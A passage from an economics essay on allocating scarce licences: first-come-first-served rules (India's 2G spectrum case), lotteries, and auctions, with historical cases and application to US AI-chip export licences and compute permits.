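S Tel challenged the cut-off in Delhi's High Court and won in 2009. The judge held that the department could not change the rules partway through. On appeal, two more judges agreed that if the government moves a deadline after people have applied, rather than setting it beforehand, it must show that it had a rational basis and did not mean to favour a few.

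On 2 February 2012 the Supreme Court declared the licences illegal and cancelled them with four months' notice. Singhvi criticised the rule itself as well as the way officials had used it. He wrote that first come, first served depends on "pure chance or accident", and that anyone with access to government files can learn that an asset is about to become available and apply first. He concluded that the state had a duty to auction natural resources.

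That went further than the Court's earlier cases. One of them, quoted in the same judgment, called auctions the usual rule but allowed for exceptions. In September 2012 five judges of the Court answered questions that the government had referred to them. They advised that the Constitution does not require an auction for every natural resource, and that the government may use another fair method for a good public purpose. Their advice left the cancellation of the 2G licences in place.

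The auction that followed in November 2012 raised about Rs 9,400 crore, a third of the government's target. The government had set a reserve price of Rs 14,000 crore for a nationwide block, more than eight times the old entry fee, and nobody bid for Delhi or Mumbai. These results are weak evidence of what the licences were worth in 2008, because by 2012 India had many more mobile operators and investors had just seen a court cancel 122 licences. Critics of the auditor still took them as proof that the loss had been imaginary.

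Companies that had lost licences and won spectrum in the new auctions could count their old entry fees towards the price. According to a later audit described in Millennium Post's *Spectrum bids* (2016), this cost the government Rs 5,476 crore. Loop Telecom, which shut down its network instead, asked for its Rs 1,455 crore fee back, and the Supreme Court of India (2022) refused.

In the criminal case, the CBI alleged that Raja had taken bribes to favour Swan and Unitech. He denied wrongdoing, and on 21 December 2017 a special court in Delhi acquitted him and all the other accused. The judge found that the prosecution had "miserably failed to prove any charge", according to Hindustan Times' *Kejriwal acquittal*. The CBI appealed in March 2018, and the High Court took six years to admit the appeal. Six different benches have had the case since then, but none has heard arguments. In February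 2026 the court adjourned it to 19 May, and there is no report of a decision since, so the acquittals stand.

The acquittals do not contradict the cancellation. The Supreme Court asked whether the department had treated applicants equally and rationally, which it could judge from the files. It said that its findings should not influence the criminal trial, where prosecutors had to prove that particular people had committed crimes. For officials who run an allocation, this means that moving a date can be enough for a court to cancel every licence, even if nobody proves a bribe.

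### Did consumers suffer?

In *The Impact of Corruption on Consumer Markets* (2015), the economist Sandip Sukhtankar examined whether the allocation had made mobile service worse. Writing before the acquittals, he counted licences sold to ineligible firms as corrupt. He compared how service in Indian areas with many such licences and areas with few changed from before the sale to after it (an earlier version, *Much Ado about Nothing*, 2012, explains the method). If subscribers had grown by 50% in areas with few of these licences but only 40% in areas with many, the ten-point gap would have been a sign of harm.

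He found that the allocation had, at worst, no effect on subscriber numbers, prices, usage, revenues, competition or quality. He attributes this to capable companies buying into the licensed firms, and to fierce competition keeping prices down. This fits the Coase theorem, the idea that if people can trade rights easily, the rights end up with whoever can use them best, regardless of who held them first.

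The comparison can't detect damage that affected every area equally, and it wasn't meant to measure lost public revenue. It is also a poor guide to chips because it depends on resale, and a foreign buyer that passes licensed chips to a better user without permission may be committing diversion. So if the wrong company gets the licence, resale can't easily correct the mistake.

### Repairing the rule

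Long public notice makes early information less valuable. If a bank needs ten days to issue a guarantee and the office gives two days' notice, a company with a tip may be the only one able to file on time. With 60 days' notice, everyone can be ready, and a company that heard a week before the others gains very little. The notice should give the opening and closing times, the quantity and the price, and reach everyone at once.

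A written definition of a complete application would have prevented the quarrel over who was first. It should list every required document, explain where and how to file, and state which date determines an applicant's place in the queue, such as the date of filing or payment. It should also explain how officials will handle small mistakes. Otherwise an official can return one company's form over a missing signature but quietly phone another company to ask for it. Officials should check eligibility before they award anything.

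Officials should also never change a date that has already passed. If far too many applications arrive, the office can cancel the round, return the fees and announce new dates for everyone. This takes time and annoys the applicants, but it prevents officials from moving the cutoff after seeing who would fall on each side of it.

Even with these three repairs, applicants still race to file in the first minute. A fixed application window removes that race. The office might accept applications from 1 March to 31 March and treat every complete one as if it had arrived at the same moment. But with one window a quarter, a company that is ready the day after a window closes must wait about three months, which matters when chips lose value quickly. The office could keep first come, first served for small, routine requests that are unlikely to use up the total, and use windows for the rest.

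A window also doesn't fix the shortage. India would still have had too little spectrum if it had treated all 575 applications as simultaneous. If companies ask for 80,000 chips and 100,000 are available, everyone gets what they asked for. If they ask for 250,000, the office needs a second rule, which it should publish before the window opens. Cutting every request by the same proportion encourages companies to ask for more than they want. A company that wants 20,000 chips and expects requests to be cut to 40% will ask for 50,000. If every company does the same, requests reach 625,000 and each company gets 16% of what it asked for. The company that asked for 50,000 then gets 8,000 chips, the same as if everyone had told the truth. If it alone had asked for only the 20,000 it wanted, it would have got less than half that.

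## Lotteries

A lottery is a simple way to choose among applicants who all filed within the same window. In the earlier example of ten companies competing for two lots of chips, learning the opening time a day early was worth about $400 million. If the office draws the two winners at random, every company has a one-in-five chance no matter when in the window it files, so the tip is worth nothing. Having a friend in the office also helps much less, although officials still decide who qualifies and what goes into the draw.

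The drawback of a lottery is that the winner may not be the best user. If a chip would earn one company $10,000 and another $2,000, choosing between them by coin toss loses $4,000 on average compared with giving it to the first company. Resale can't easily correct this when the chips are exported.

Beijing has allocated car licence plates by lottery since 2011 and does not let winners sell them, while Shanghai auctions its plates. The economist Shanjun Li compared the two systems in *Better Lucky Than Rich?* (2018). He found that the lottery led to less congestion and pollution than an auction would have, because people who would pay the most for a plate also tend to cause more of both with their cars. But the loss from giving plates to people who valued them less was larger, and Li estimated the net cost to Beijing at billions of dollars for 2012 alone.

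### Equal and weighted draws

Every applicant has one entry in an equal draw, while a weighted draw gives some applicants more. For example, the office might give four entries to a company with a powered data centre and one to a company without. If there is only one prize, the company with the data centre is four times as likely to win. The advantage shrinks when there are many prizes, because nobody can win twice. If a single entry has a 30% chance of winning, four entries have a chance of about 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which is about two and a half times as high.

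Weighting a lottery recovers some of the value that a purely random draw gives up. It also revives disputes about merit, because applicants will lobby over the weights and exaggerate whatever earns them a higher one. Officials should therefore base weights only on facts they can check. They should also fix the size of each lot, since applicants who can win whatever they ask for will ask for the maximum.

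### A draw that outsiders can check

An official who draws in private can simply draw again until a friend wins. The office can rule this out with a few public steps:

1. It picks a long secret number, called a seed, and publishes the seed's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the seed, but that doesn't reveal it. The office can't change the seed later without changing the fingerprint.
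2. It closes entries, removes ineligible applicants and publishes the final numbered list.
3. It waits for a random number that it doesn't control, such as the winning numbers of a national lottery on a date it named in advance.
4. It reveals the seed. For each entry, anyone can now combine the seed, the public number and the entry number, and compute the hash of the result. The entries with the lowest hashes win.

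If the office used only its own seed, an official who knew it could work out the winning entry numbers while the list was still open. The public number prevents this, and the seed protects against anyone who can predict or influence the public number. An outside auditor should hold a copy of the seed, because an official who dislikes the result could otherwise claim to have lost it.

All this proves only that the office drew fairly from the list. One company may still have filled half the list.

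### How entries use up the prize

If a lottery has a prize worth V and N entries that each cost c, each entry has a one-in-N chance of winning and an expected gain of V/N − c. People keep entering while that gain is positive, so N rises until V/N is close to c. By then the entrants have together spent N × c, which is almost the full value of the prize.

With a prize of $10 million and an entry cost of $1,000, it works out like this:

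| Entries | Average value of an entry | Expected gain per entry | Total spent on entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1 million |
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $5 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $10 million |

Making entry cheaper doesn't help. At $10 an entry, people would make a million entries and still spend $10 million.

The amount wasted depends on where the money goes. If the $1,000 for each entry pays for engineers and lawyers, the whole $10 million is wasted. If $900 of it is a fee to the office and $100 is paperwork, the office collects $9 million and only $1 million is wasted. A strict limit on entries also reduces waste. If only 40 companies qualify and each can enter once, they spend $40,000 in total, and each has a chance worth $250,000. But each company then has a good reason to set up a subsidiary that can enter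 too.

### Mobile telephone licences

In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses use of the American airwaves, had two mobile telephone licences to award in each of 734 local markets. It first compared applicants in hearings. It received nearly 200 applications for the 30 largest markets, more than 350 for the next 30 and more than 550 for the 30 after that, according to *Cellular licenses* in the trade publication RCR Wireless. Congress had refused to allow auctions but approved lotteries, so the FCC awarded the remaining 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989.

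The FCC allowed each citizen one entry per market and required entrants to show that they had the money and skill to build a network. Firms known as application mills soon produced the engineering and financial documents in bulk, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, puts the waste at $500 million to $1 billion, citing a 1993 study he wrote with Robert Michaels. That comes to between $1,250 and $2,500 per application.

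Hazlett adds that the Treasury lost several times that sum by giving the licences away. If so, entrants wasted only a fraction of the rent, less than the algebra predicts. The algebra assumes everyone who could profit from entering does so, but most Americans had probably never heard of the draw.

Requiring paperwork was a poor way to limit the number of applicants. Winners were drawn at random, so better documents couldn't improve anyone's odds, and many winners then sold their licences to companies that wanted to run networks. A cash fee equal to the cost of the paperwork would have deterred about as many people, and the government would have kept the money. Congress authorised auctions in 1993.

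### Oil and gas leases

The federal government charged $10 a ticket in its lottery for oil and gas leases, which ran from 1959 to 1987, and allowed each citizen one ticket per parcel. Haspel (1985), who was an economist at the Interior Department, writes in *Drilling for Dollars* that before the lottery, oilmen fought to be first to file whenever an old lease lapsed. An article from the Cato Institute explains that the department's Bureau of Land Management then began to treat all filings within a ten-day period as simultaneous and to draw the winner.

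People found ways round the limit. By 1980 middlemen were offering strangers in bars a drink to sign a blank application and a form giving up any winnings. An oil company could then order 50 entries for a parcel. Other firms, called filing services, sold entries to the public, some falsely promising riches. The department estimated that these services took in more than $100 million a year, according to *Issues Surrounding Continuation Of The Noncompetitive Oil And Gas Lottery System* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The government collected $63.7 million in filing fees in 1983.

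The department raised the fee from $10 to $25 in 1981 and $75 in 1982, which gives a rough test of the algebra. Filings fell from about 5 million a year to 1.2 million, and revenue rose by $50 million to almost $100 million. If the fee were the only cost of entering, filings would have fallen by a factor of 7.5 and revenue would not have changed. The smaller fall would make sense if each filing also cost about $10 in time and trouble, because the total cost would then have risen about fourfold, from $20 to $85. The close fit may be luck, however, since about half of the filings came through services that charged at least $40 per filing.

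A deposit had an even larger effect. From 1984 every applicant had to put down the first year's rent, about $1,500 for an average lease, and losers got it back after the draw. At 10% interest, tying up $1,500 for ten weeks costs only about $29, but someone who filed on 100 parcels now needed $150,000. Filings fell from 77 a parcel in September 1983 to 14 in August 1984. Falling oil prices, regulators' closure of some filing services and a recent ten-month suspension of the lottery also contributed to the drop.

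Officials' mistakes in classifying land did at least as much to discredit the lottery. By law, land over a known oil or gas field had to be auctioned, and only other land could go into the lottery. In 1983 officials put 14 leases near producing wells at Amos Draw, Wyoming, into the lottery. According to GAO's *Mineral Revenues* (1989), the government got $1.2 million in fees, and the winners reportedly resold the leases at once for $50 million to $100 million. Investigators found no evidence of fraud in that year's awards, but anyone who knew that a parcel had been misclassified would have known to enter the lottery for it.

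Congress wanted more revenue, and in December 1987 it required the bureau to offer all land at auction first. The Act did not expressly abolish the lottery, but the bureau concluded that Congress meant to end it, according to a law-journal article, *Federal Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Reform Act of 1987*. The states also had a reason to want auctions, because they received half of the winning bids but no share of the lottery fees.

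Auctions did not clearly raise more than lotteries on ordinary land. In the bureau's test sales, land that would previously have gone into the lottery brought in $8.67 an acre, compared with $3.52 under the lottery in 1987, but GAO could not tell how much of the difference came from the oil market or the quality of the land. Wyoming had switched its own state leases from a lottery to auctions in 1983, and its revenue fell from $28.86 to $24.32 an acre. Haspel attributes part of the fall to lower oil prices and a higher royalty rate, and much of the rest to the auctions. The best parcels brought in more at auction, but the poor ones attracted few bidders, even though many people would still buy a lottery ticket for them.

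### H-1B visas

The H-1B is a temporary American work visa for skilled foreigners, and employers compete for 85,000 new ones a year. Until 2023 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) drew from registrations, which cost $10 each, so a person registered by five employers had five chances. In the draw for fiscal year 2024 USCIS selected about a quarter of all registrations, so five registrations gave a person roughly a 76% chance of selection, for an extra $40 in fees.

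Several employers could genuinely want to hire the same person, but they were not allowed to work together to improve that person's odds. The figures in USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* (2026) suggest that many did.

| Fiscal year | Registrations for people registered once | Registrations for people registered more than once |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 241,299 | 28,125 |
| 2022 | 211,304 | 90,143 |
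| 2023 | 309,241 | 165,180 |
| 2024 | 350,103 | 408,891 |
| 2025 | 423,028 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | 336,153 | 7,828 |

For the 2025 draw, USCIS began selecting people instead of registrations, using passport numbers to identify them. Extra registrations no longer improved anyone's odds, and the number of extra registrations fell by 88% in a year. USCIS also credits its fraud investigations for the drop. The registration fee rose to $215, as the law firm Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) notes, but only after most of the drop.

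The draw by person treated applicants equally but ignored how much employers wanted them. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a rule that took effect in February 2026, now gives each person between one and four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with others for the same occupation and area. An employer can improve a person's odds by offering a higher wage, as the department intended, but could also try to do so by misdescribing the job or its location.

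In the first weighted draw, 17.7% of the selected registrations were at the lowest wage level, according to Financial Express' *H-1B registrations tumble 38% in FY27*. That figure is weak evidence of the weighting's effect without the share of lowest-wage registrations in the whole pool. The government had also imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers abroad, and registrations fell from 343,981 to about 211,600. Immigration firms reported much higher selection rates and attributed them largely to the smaller pool, according to Business Standard's *H-1B visa lottery FY2027*.

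USCIS draws more winners than it has places because some employers never file a petition. For fiscal year 2026, it selected 118,660 people for 85,000 H-1B visas. The agency can hold a second draw if too few petitions arrive, but *H-1B FY2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that it did not need one in 2026. A chip office would be safer drawing a ranked reserve list instead of extra winners, since too many winners could push exports over the cap.

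### Applicants with many accounts

A lottery with one entry per person works because organisers can check passports. A cloud company that offers computing time online may have no equivalent check, since one customer can open a thousand accounts under different names. *Reversing Reserve Logic* (Odahara, 2026) considers how to award a single slot in that situation, with accelerator time and concert tickets as its motivating examples. In its solution, each account posts a deposit instead of entering a lottery. Only the account with the highest deposit can win, and sometimes the operator should give the slot to nobody.

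The model has two kinds of applicant. Genuine users, such as small research teams, value the slot highly, but some can't raise much cash. A reseller values it less but can post any deposit up to the maximum. The operator can't tell the two apart. It ignores the number of accounts because that is easy to fake. For each account, it considers only that account's deposit and the highest rival deposit.

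A high runner-up deposit makes it more likely that the leader is a reseller. Suppose two genuine users can each deposit some amount between zero and $10,000, with every amount equally likely. A genuine user competes with one other user, whose deposit averages $5,000, while a reseller competes with both, and the higher of their deposits averages about $6,700.

If the slot is worth $15,000 to a genuine user and $9,500 to the reseller, Odahara's formulas give the following rule for a leader who deposits the full $10,000:

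| Runner-up's deposit | Slot | Leader's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $5,450 | Leader gets it | Refunded |
| About $5,450 to $8,600 | Leader gets it | Kept |
| Above about $8,600 | Nobody gets it | Kept |

A reseller that deposits $10,000 would get the slot 74% of the time and lose the deposit 70% of the time. The average gain and the average loss are both about $7,030, so it can expect no profit, and even a small cost of opening an account makes it better off staying away. Extra accounts don't help, because only the largest deposit can win, and a second large one makes the leader look more suspicious.

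Once the reseller stays away, every withheld slot would otherwise have gone to a genuine user. In the example, the operator withholds the slot about 2.9% of the time. Genuine users are still 4.7% better off than under the best rule that always awards the slot, because the operator can refund deposits more often.

These results come from a model, and nobody has tested the rule on real customers. The operator would need to know roughly what the slot is worth to each kind of applicant and how much cash genuine users can raise. Losing applicants can also forfeit their deposits, and a university would be angry to lose its money because somebody else had made a large deposit. An export licensing office has an easier option. It already has to identify the companies that apply, so it can trace each one to its ultimate parent and give the whole group a single entry.

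## Auctions

An auction avoids the main drawback of a lottery, because bids show what a licence is worth to each applicant. The best-known argument for selling licences is in the economist Ronald Coase's *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), which is about radio frequencies.

American officials then held hearings to choose among applicants for broadcasting licences. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that only a limited number of stations can operate without interfering with one another, so the government had to control who broadcast. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are limited too, and people buy and sell them. A regulator can restrict a transmitter's power and location to prevent interference and still sell the right to run it. Owners were already selling stations privately with their licences, so licences had a market price, but the public received none of the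 money.

The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) opens with a passage listing competitors for a radio frequency, including the police, taxi firms, oil prospectors and film companies. Coase thought prices would be especially useful when uses vary this much. Officials face much the same problem when they have to compare a drug company's need for chips with a search engine's.

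In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, suggested selling radio frequencies. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that regulators, broadcasters and academic experts dismissed the idea when Coase took it up. New Zealand held the first spectrum auction in 1989, and the United States followed in 1994. Hazlett attributes the American delay partly to regulators' wish to influence what stations broadcast, which the Constitution largely prevented them from dictating. An auction removes much of the power that officials have over applicants when they can refuse a licence.

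### Three formats for identical licences

Suppose an office has ten licences to sell, each for 10,000 chips. Four companies want 14 between them, and a licence is worth the following to each:

| Company | Licences wanted | Value of a licence, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $10,000 |
| B | 3 | $8,000 |
| C | 2 | $7,500 for one, $7,000 for another |
| D | 3 | $3,000 |

In a sealed pay-your-bid auction, each company secretly submits a price for every licence it wants. The office accepts the ten highest offers and charges each winner what it offered. A company that offers the full amount a licence is worth to it gains nothing by winning, so everyone offers less and tries to guess the lowest price that will still win. This makes information about rivals valuable. If A planned to offer $9,000 a chip for six licences and learns that $7,100 would be enough, it saves $1,900 on each of 60,000 chips,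 or $114 million.

A uniform-price auction uses the same sealed offers and ranking, but all winners pay one market-clearing price, which in one common version is the highest losing offer. If all four companies offer their true values, A wins six licences, B three and C one. The highest losing offer is C's $7,000, so every winner pays $7,000 a chip and the government receives $700 million. A company that wants only one licence can safely offer its full value, because its offer affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Small bidders therefore don't need to spend money studying their rivals.

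In an ascending clock auction, the office announces a low price and asks how many licences each company wants. It raises the price each round until requests no longer exceed supply, and companies may reduce their requests but not increase them. Here D drops out at $3,000, which cuts total requests from 14 to 11, and C gives up one licence at $7,000. The result is the same as in the sealed uniform-price auction, but bidders learn how much others are willing to pay as the price rises. This helps when nobody is sure what a licence is worth, because otherwise the most optimistic bidder tends to win and overpay, a problem called the winner's curse.

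### Why a large bidder asks for less

Company A can do much better by asking for five licences instead of six. C then wins both of the licences it wants, and the highest losing offer is D's $3,000.

| | A asks for six | A asks for five |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $7,000 | $3,000 |
| A's gain | $180 million | $350 million |
| Government revenue | $700 million | $300 million |

A gives up a $30 million gain on the sixth licence but saves $4,000 on each of its other 50,000 chips, or $200 million in total. Economists call this demand reduction. It costs the government $400 million, and one licence goes to a company that values it less. A bidder that wants only one licence can't gain this way, because it has no other licences to save on.

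In a sealed auction, A would have to guess that one licence makes such a difference, unless someone in the office showed it the other offers. In a clock auction where the office publishes total requests after each round, A can see that requests exceed supply by one once D leaves, and can stop the clock by dropping a licence. The office can make this harder by not publishing those totals.

A reserve price is a more reliable remedy. If the office refuses to sell below $6,400 a chip, A gains no more than $180 million by asking for five licences, so it may as well ask for six. But to choose that figure, the office would need a good idea of what the licences are worth to the bidders, which is what it hoped to learn from the auction.

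### American spectrum auctions

A few years before its first auction, the FCC was giving away similar licences by lottery. In July 1994 it auctioned its first ten licences, for paging services, and raised $617 million. In March 1995 it sold 99 licences for mobile telephone networks for $7 billion. By the end of 2008 it had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

The FCC usually sold licences for different places at the same time. Bidding on all of them stayed open over many rounds until nobody wanted to raise any price, so a company could switch from one city to another as prices changed. Export licences for the same chip would be simpler to sell because they are much alike.

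Hazlett and colleagues call the auctions a textbook success and estimate that they avoided about $17 billion in losses to the American economy. That figure is weak evidence because it is a rule of thumb, roughly a third of the revenue. Dozens of countries have since copied the method, which is better evidence of its success. High bids don't guarantee a profitable business, though. The paging licences proved a poor investment because mobile phones soon replaced pagers, but the buyers bore the loss.

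An auction also leaves the government to decide how much to sell. Hazlett and colleagues complain that American regulators released too little spectrum for mobile networks, and suggest that auctions may have made the shortage worse.

### Collusion, deterred entry and bad reserve prices

The economist Paul Klemperer, who helped design Britain's auction of 3G mobile licences, reviewed auction failures in his 2002 article *What Really Matters in Auction Design*. He argued that auctioneers should worry less about fine points of theory and more about the usual concerns of competition policy, such as whether bidders collude and whether enough of them take part.

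Bidders can collude without speaking to each other. In 1999 Germany auctioned ten blocks of spectrum and required each new bid to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with DM 18.18 million per megahertz on five blocks and DM 20 million on the other five. Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. Its rival T-Mobil took this as an offer to split the blocks at DM 20 million, and the auction ended after two rounds.

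In an American spectrum auction in 1996–97, US West was competing with McLeod for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been winning. It used the last three digits to signal that it was retaliating for McLeod's bids on lot 378, and McLeod gave up on Rochester. Officials can prevent such signals by allowing only round-number bids and hiding bidders' identities.

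Companies may not enter an auction if they expect to lose. Britain offered five 3G licences in 2000 when it had four established operators, so at least one newcomer was certain to win, and the sale raised about €650 per inhabitant. The Netherlands offered five licences when it had five established operators, and raised about €170 per inhabitant. Klemperer suggests letting the price rise until only one more bidder remains than there are licences, then asking for sealed final offers. A weaker company has some chance in the sealed round, which gives it a reason to enter.

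When too few bidders enter an auction, only the reserve price protects the seller from a low sale price. Nine companies planned to bid for Switzerland's four 3G licences in 2000, but mergers and joint bids left only four by the time of the sale. The reserve was so low that the government raised only about €20 per inhabitant. A reserve can also be too high, as India's was in 2012. Turkey made a more unusual mistake when it sold two licences one after the other and set the reserve for the second at the winning price of the first. One company bid so much for the first licence that nobody wanted the second at that price, so the winner faced no new competitor.

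### The Powder River Basin coal sale

Insiders can still profit from an auction if they learn the seller's private valuation or influence the minimum price. In China, politically connected companies have bought public land at a discount. GAO's *Analysis Of The Powder River Basin Federal Coal Lease Sale* (1983) describes in detail a long dispute in the United States over coal leases in the basin.

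On 28 April 1982 the Interior Department held the largest federal coal sale in history, offering 1.6 billion tons in Wyoming and Montana. In February its regional office had calculated a minimum acceptable bid for each tract. The department normally published these figures about a month before a sale. In early March the office sent them to the Bureau of Land Management without marking them confidential. The bureau's staff expected to publish them within days and didn't guard them closely.

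On 19 March the department replaced the minimums with lower "entry level" bids. This cut the total needed to open bidding on the 19 tracts then planned from $117.4 million to $70.6 million. Officials feared that the original figures would discourage companies in a weak market. They expected competition to raise the price, and planned to decide after the sale whether each bid matched fair market value. The department made the change less than six weeks before the sale, and GAO found no written analysis to support it.

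A week later the regional manager warned headquarters that some people in the coal industry had the original minimums. One official told GAO that a company representative had contacted him on 25 March and knew two of the minimums to three decimal places.

The leak became more serious when the department decided to keep the minimums secret instead of publishing them as planned. If it had published them, a bidder who saw them early would have gained only a few weeks' notice. With the minimums secret, anyone who had them knew what the government's experts thought a tract was worth, while other bidders did not.

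Newspapers reported allegations that companies had used the figures to press for lower minimums, but GAO could not confirm them. Many officials said a leak had occurred, but none could explain how. Companies either declined to comment or denied lobbying, and the department said it had decided on the change before it knew of any leak. That doesn't rule out the alleged lobbying, because the figures had already been in a poorly guarded office for 17 days when officials made the decision.

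There was little of the expected competition. Of the 13 tracts on offer, eight attracted one bid, three attracted two and two attracted none. The bids came to $54.7 million, only $2 million above the entry levels. Six of the 11 tracts with bids extended existing mines and were of little use to anyone but the mine's owner. Some of those near Colstrip, Montana, drew bids of $26 an acre. GAO concluded that auctioning such coal was pointless, and recommended that Congress let the department negotiate a price instead, under strict controls.

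The department accepted $67.2 million in bids at this sale and a smaller one in October, slightly below its original estimate of $70.7 million. GAO thought the coal was worth about $100 million more. It kept the department's method but removed three adjustments it considered unjustified. GAO (1984), which answers each of the department's objections, attributes $37 million of the difference to an adjustment for production rates, $36 million to one for small-business taxes, $16 million to a policy of halving the value of some small tracts, and the remaining $11 million to indirect effects.

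The department replied that valuation is a matter of judgement and that GAO had not shown that anyone would have paid the extra $100 million. It also noted that the tract used for comparison had sold for $68 million in 1980 and only $22 million in 1982. GAO regarded the later price as close to a distress-sale price. Even when GAO used that price to set the lowest acceptable value for new mines, it found only one of five bids clearly acceptable.

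Two tracts support GAO's view that some bidders would have paid more. In April the department rejected an $11 million bid for the Rocky Butte tract. The same company, again the only bidder, offered $22 million in October. The department had originally set a minimum of about $52,000 for another tract, Cook Mountain, but an oversight left it on offer at $4.45 million, 85 times as much, and a company bid exactly that. A lone bidder has no reason to offer more than the minimum, so the minimum effectively becomes the price. But two tracts can't show that the government could have obtained the whole $100 million. Besides the bids, the government also stood to receive a 12.5% royalty on the coal that leaseholders produced.

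In July 1983, the department's inspector general identified several apparent leaks but did not fully resolve what had happened. He also found, according to GAO (1984), that two senior officials had accepted an expensive restaurant dinner from a coal industry representative. GAO (1984) judged his investigation inadequate and incomplete, and GAO's *Deficiencies in the Department of the Interior OIG investigation* urged the Secretary of the Interior to resolve the remaining questions.

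Congress suspended regional coal sales while a commission under David Linowes, a professor at the University of Illinois, examined the department's methods. The commission concluded in 1984 that the department had made serious errors of judgement in running the sale. Three decades later, GAO was still recommending that the bureau use more than one method to value its coal, according to IPS News.

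### Would auctions work for chip licences?

Direct proposals to auction chip export licences are hard to find, as most of the debate concerns how many chips to allow. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, suggest a limit based on total computing power. They estimate that the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, and would let the ratio fall to about eight or nine to one. If America had the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China had 1 million, a ratio of eight to one would allow China 250,000 more. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would stop sales whenever the ratio fell below ten to one, which would allow China no more chips in this example.

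Neither proposal includes an auction, though officials could use one to divide the 250,000 chips. The most serious objection is that the highest bidder may be the most dangerous user. A weapons laboratory with a state budget could easily outbid a hospital or a games company, and might bid through a harmless-looking subsidiary.

The office would therefore have to screen bidders first. It would check each company's owners, customers and data centres, and admit only companies it would be willing to license whatever they bid. This brings back official judgement, so an insider could still admit a doubtful company or exclude a good one, but could no longer choose how many chips a company gets or what it pays.

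Excluding one rival can still be very valuable to another bidder. If the office keeps B out of the auction described above, requests fall to 11 and the price drops from $7,000 to $3,000. A wins the same six licences but gains $420 million instead of $180 million. Officials should therefore give written reasons for exclusions and finish any appeals before bidding starts. If the reasons are secret, a security-cleared reviewer from outside the office should examine them.

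Auctions may also have too few bidders. The January 2026 rule sets a separate limit for each chip, and only Nvidia sells the H200, so an auction of H200 licences among exporters would have one bidder, as most of the coal tracts did. Adding AMD would make little difference, because its MI325X accounts for only a few per cent of the chips the rule could allow.

The office could ask Chinese buyers to bid instead, since several large companies want these chips. But the Chinese government could tell them to coordinate their bids or not to bid. Nvidia could also take part of the rent before the auction by raising its price, since a buyer who pays $5,000 more for a chip will offer $5,000 less for the licence. The US government's 25% charge on these chip sales would reduce bids in the same way if buyers pay it.

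Chinese alternatives also limit the price. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A buyer will pay for that advantage but can buy from Huawei if the licence costs more than the advantage is worth.

Rich companies may also outbid better users. The simplest answer is to cap how many licences each corporate group can win. With a cap of three in the example, A, B, C and D together ask for 11 licences, one more than the ten available. D, which values a licence at $3,000 a chip, is now among the winners, and the price is also $3,000. Government revenue falls to $300 million even if nobody tries to manipulate the price. If A then asked for only two licences, there would be no losing offer to set the price, so a capped auction needs a reserve price. With a reserve of $5,000 a chip, the office would sell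 eight licences for $400 million and keep two.

Another option is to reserve a share for universities and small companies, which would bid only against each other. The FCC tried this in 1996 with a block of mobile licences for smaller firms, and let them pay in instalments. The firms bid about $10 billion in total, but many could not pay. The largest winner, NextWave, filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and its licences sat idle for years while it fought the FCC in court. Chips would lose most of their value over a delay that long. An office that reserves a share should take full payment before it issues a licence, and offer the licence to the next bidder if the money doesn't arrive.

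### Tradable compute permits

Two proposals from 2026 apply similar ideas to computing power itself. Both use cap and trade, in which a government limits the number of permits and lets companies buy and sell them. They differ on whether companies should pay for their initial permits.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would give them away. They want to reduce the energy that AI uses and help smaller companies compete. Their cap covers only inference, the running of finished models for customers, because they fear that a limit on training would harm research. Each large company would receive an annual allowance:

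allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computation the company does, and the benchmark is how much energy the regulator thinks each unit of computation should need. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it, for example for a company that uses clean energy, or lower it as a penalty.

Suppose two companies each do 1,000 units of computation and the benchmark is 10 kilowatt-hours a unit. Each gets permits for 10,000 kilowatt-hours. One company needs only 8 kilowatt-hours a unit, so it has permits for 2,000 kilowatt-hours left over. It can sell them to the other company, which needs 12 a unit, or save them for a later year.

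Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model compute less under the permit system. Without permits, a company does (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) units of computation, where a is the cost of a unit and k describes how quickly extra computation improves results. Adding a permit price of b per unit changes this to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If k and a are both 1 and b is 3, the company does half as much computation.

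The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula. A company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so using even a free permit costs it b. In this model, selling the permits would reduce computation by the same amount as giving them away, and the public would get the money.

Bornstein and Bedi prefer free permits because they expect companies to move abroad rather than pay, which they call "AI leakage". This worry is reasonable for one country acting alone, but it matters less for export licences, because a foreign buyer can't escape American controls by moving to another country where they also apply.

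Free permits also have problems. Regulators sometimes base allowances on past use, a method called grandfathering. This favours established companies and encourages them to use more while the regulator is measuring. The benchmark method avoids some of these problems but weakens the cap. If every company doubles its computation and the regulator tightens the benchmark by 10%, total allowances rise by 80%. Each company can also lobby officials to change its assistance factor.

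In Plan A, published in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors recommend how governments could slow AI development enough to make it safe. Countries would agree to limit their production of robots and computing hardware. They would sell permits to the highest bidders, let companies trade them, and give the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

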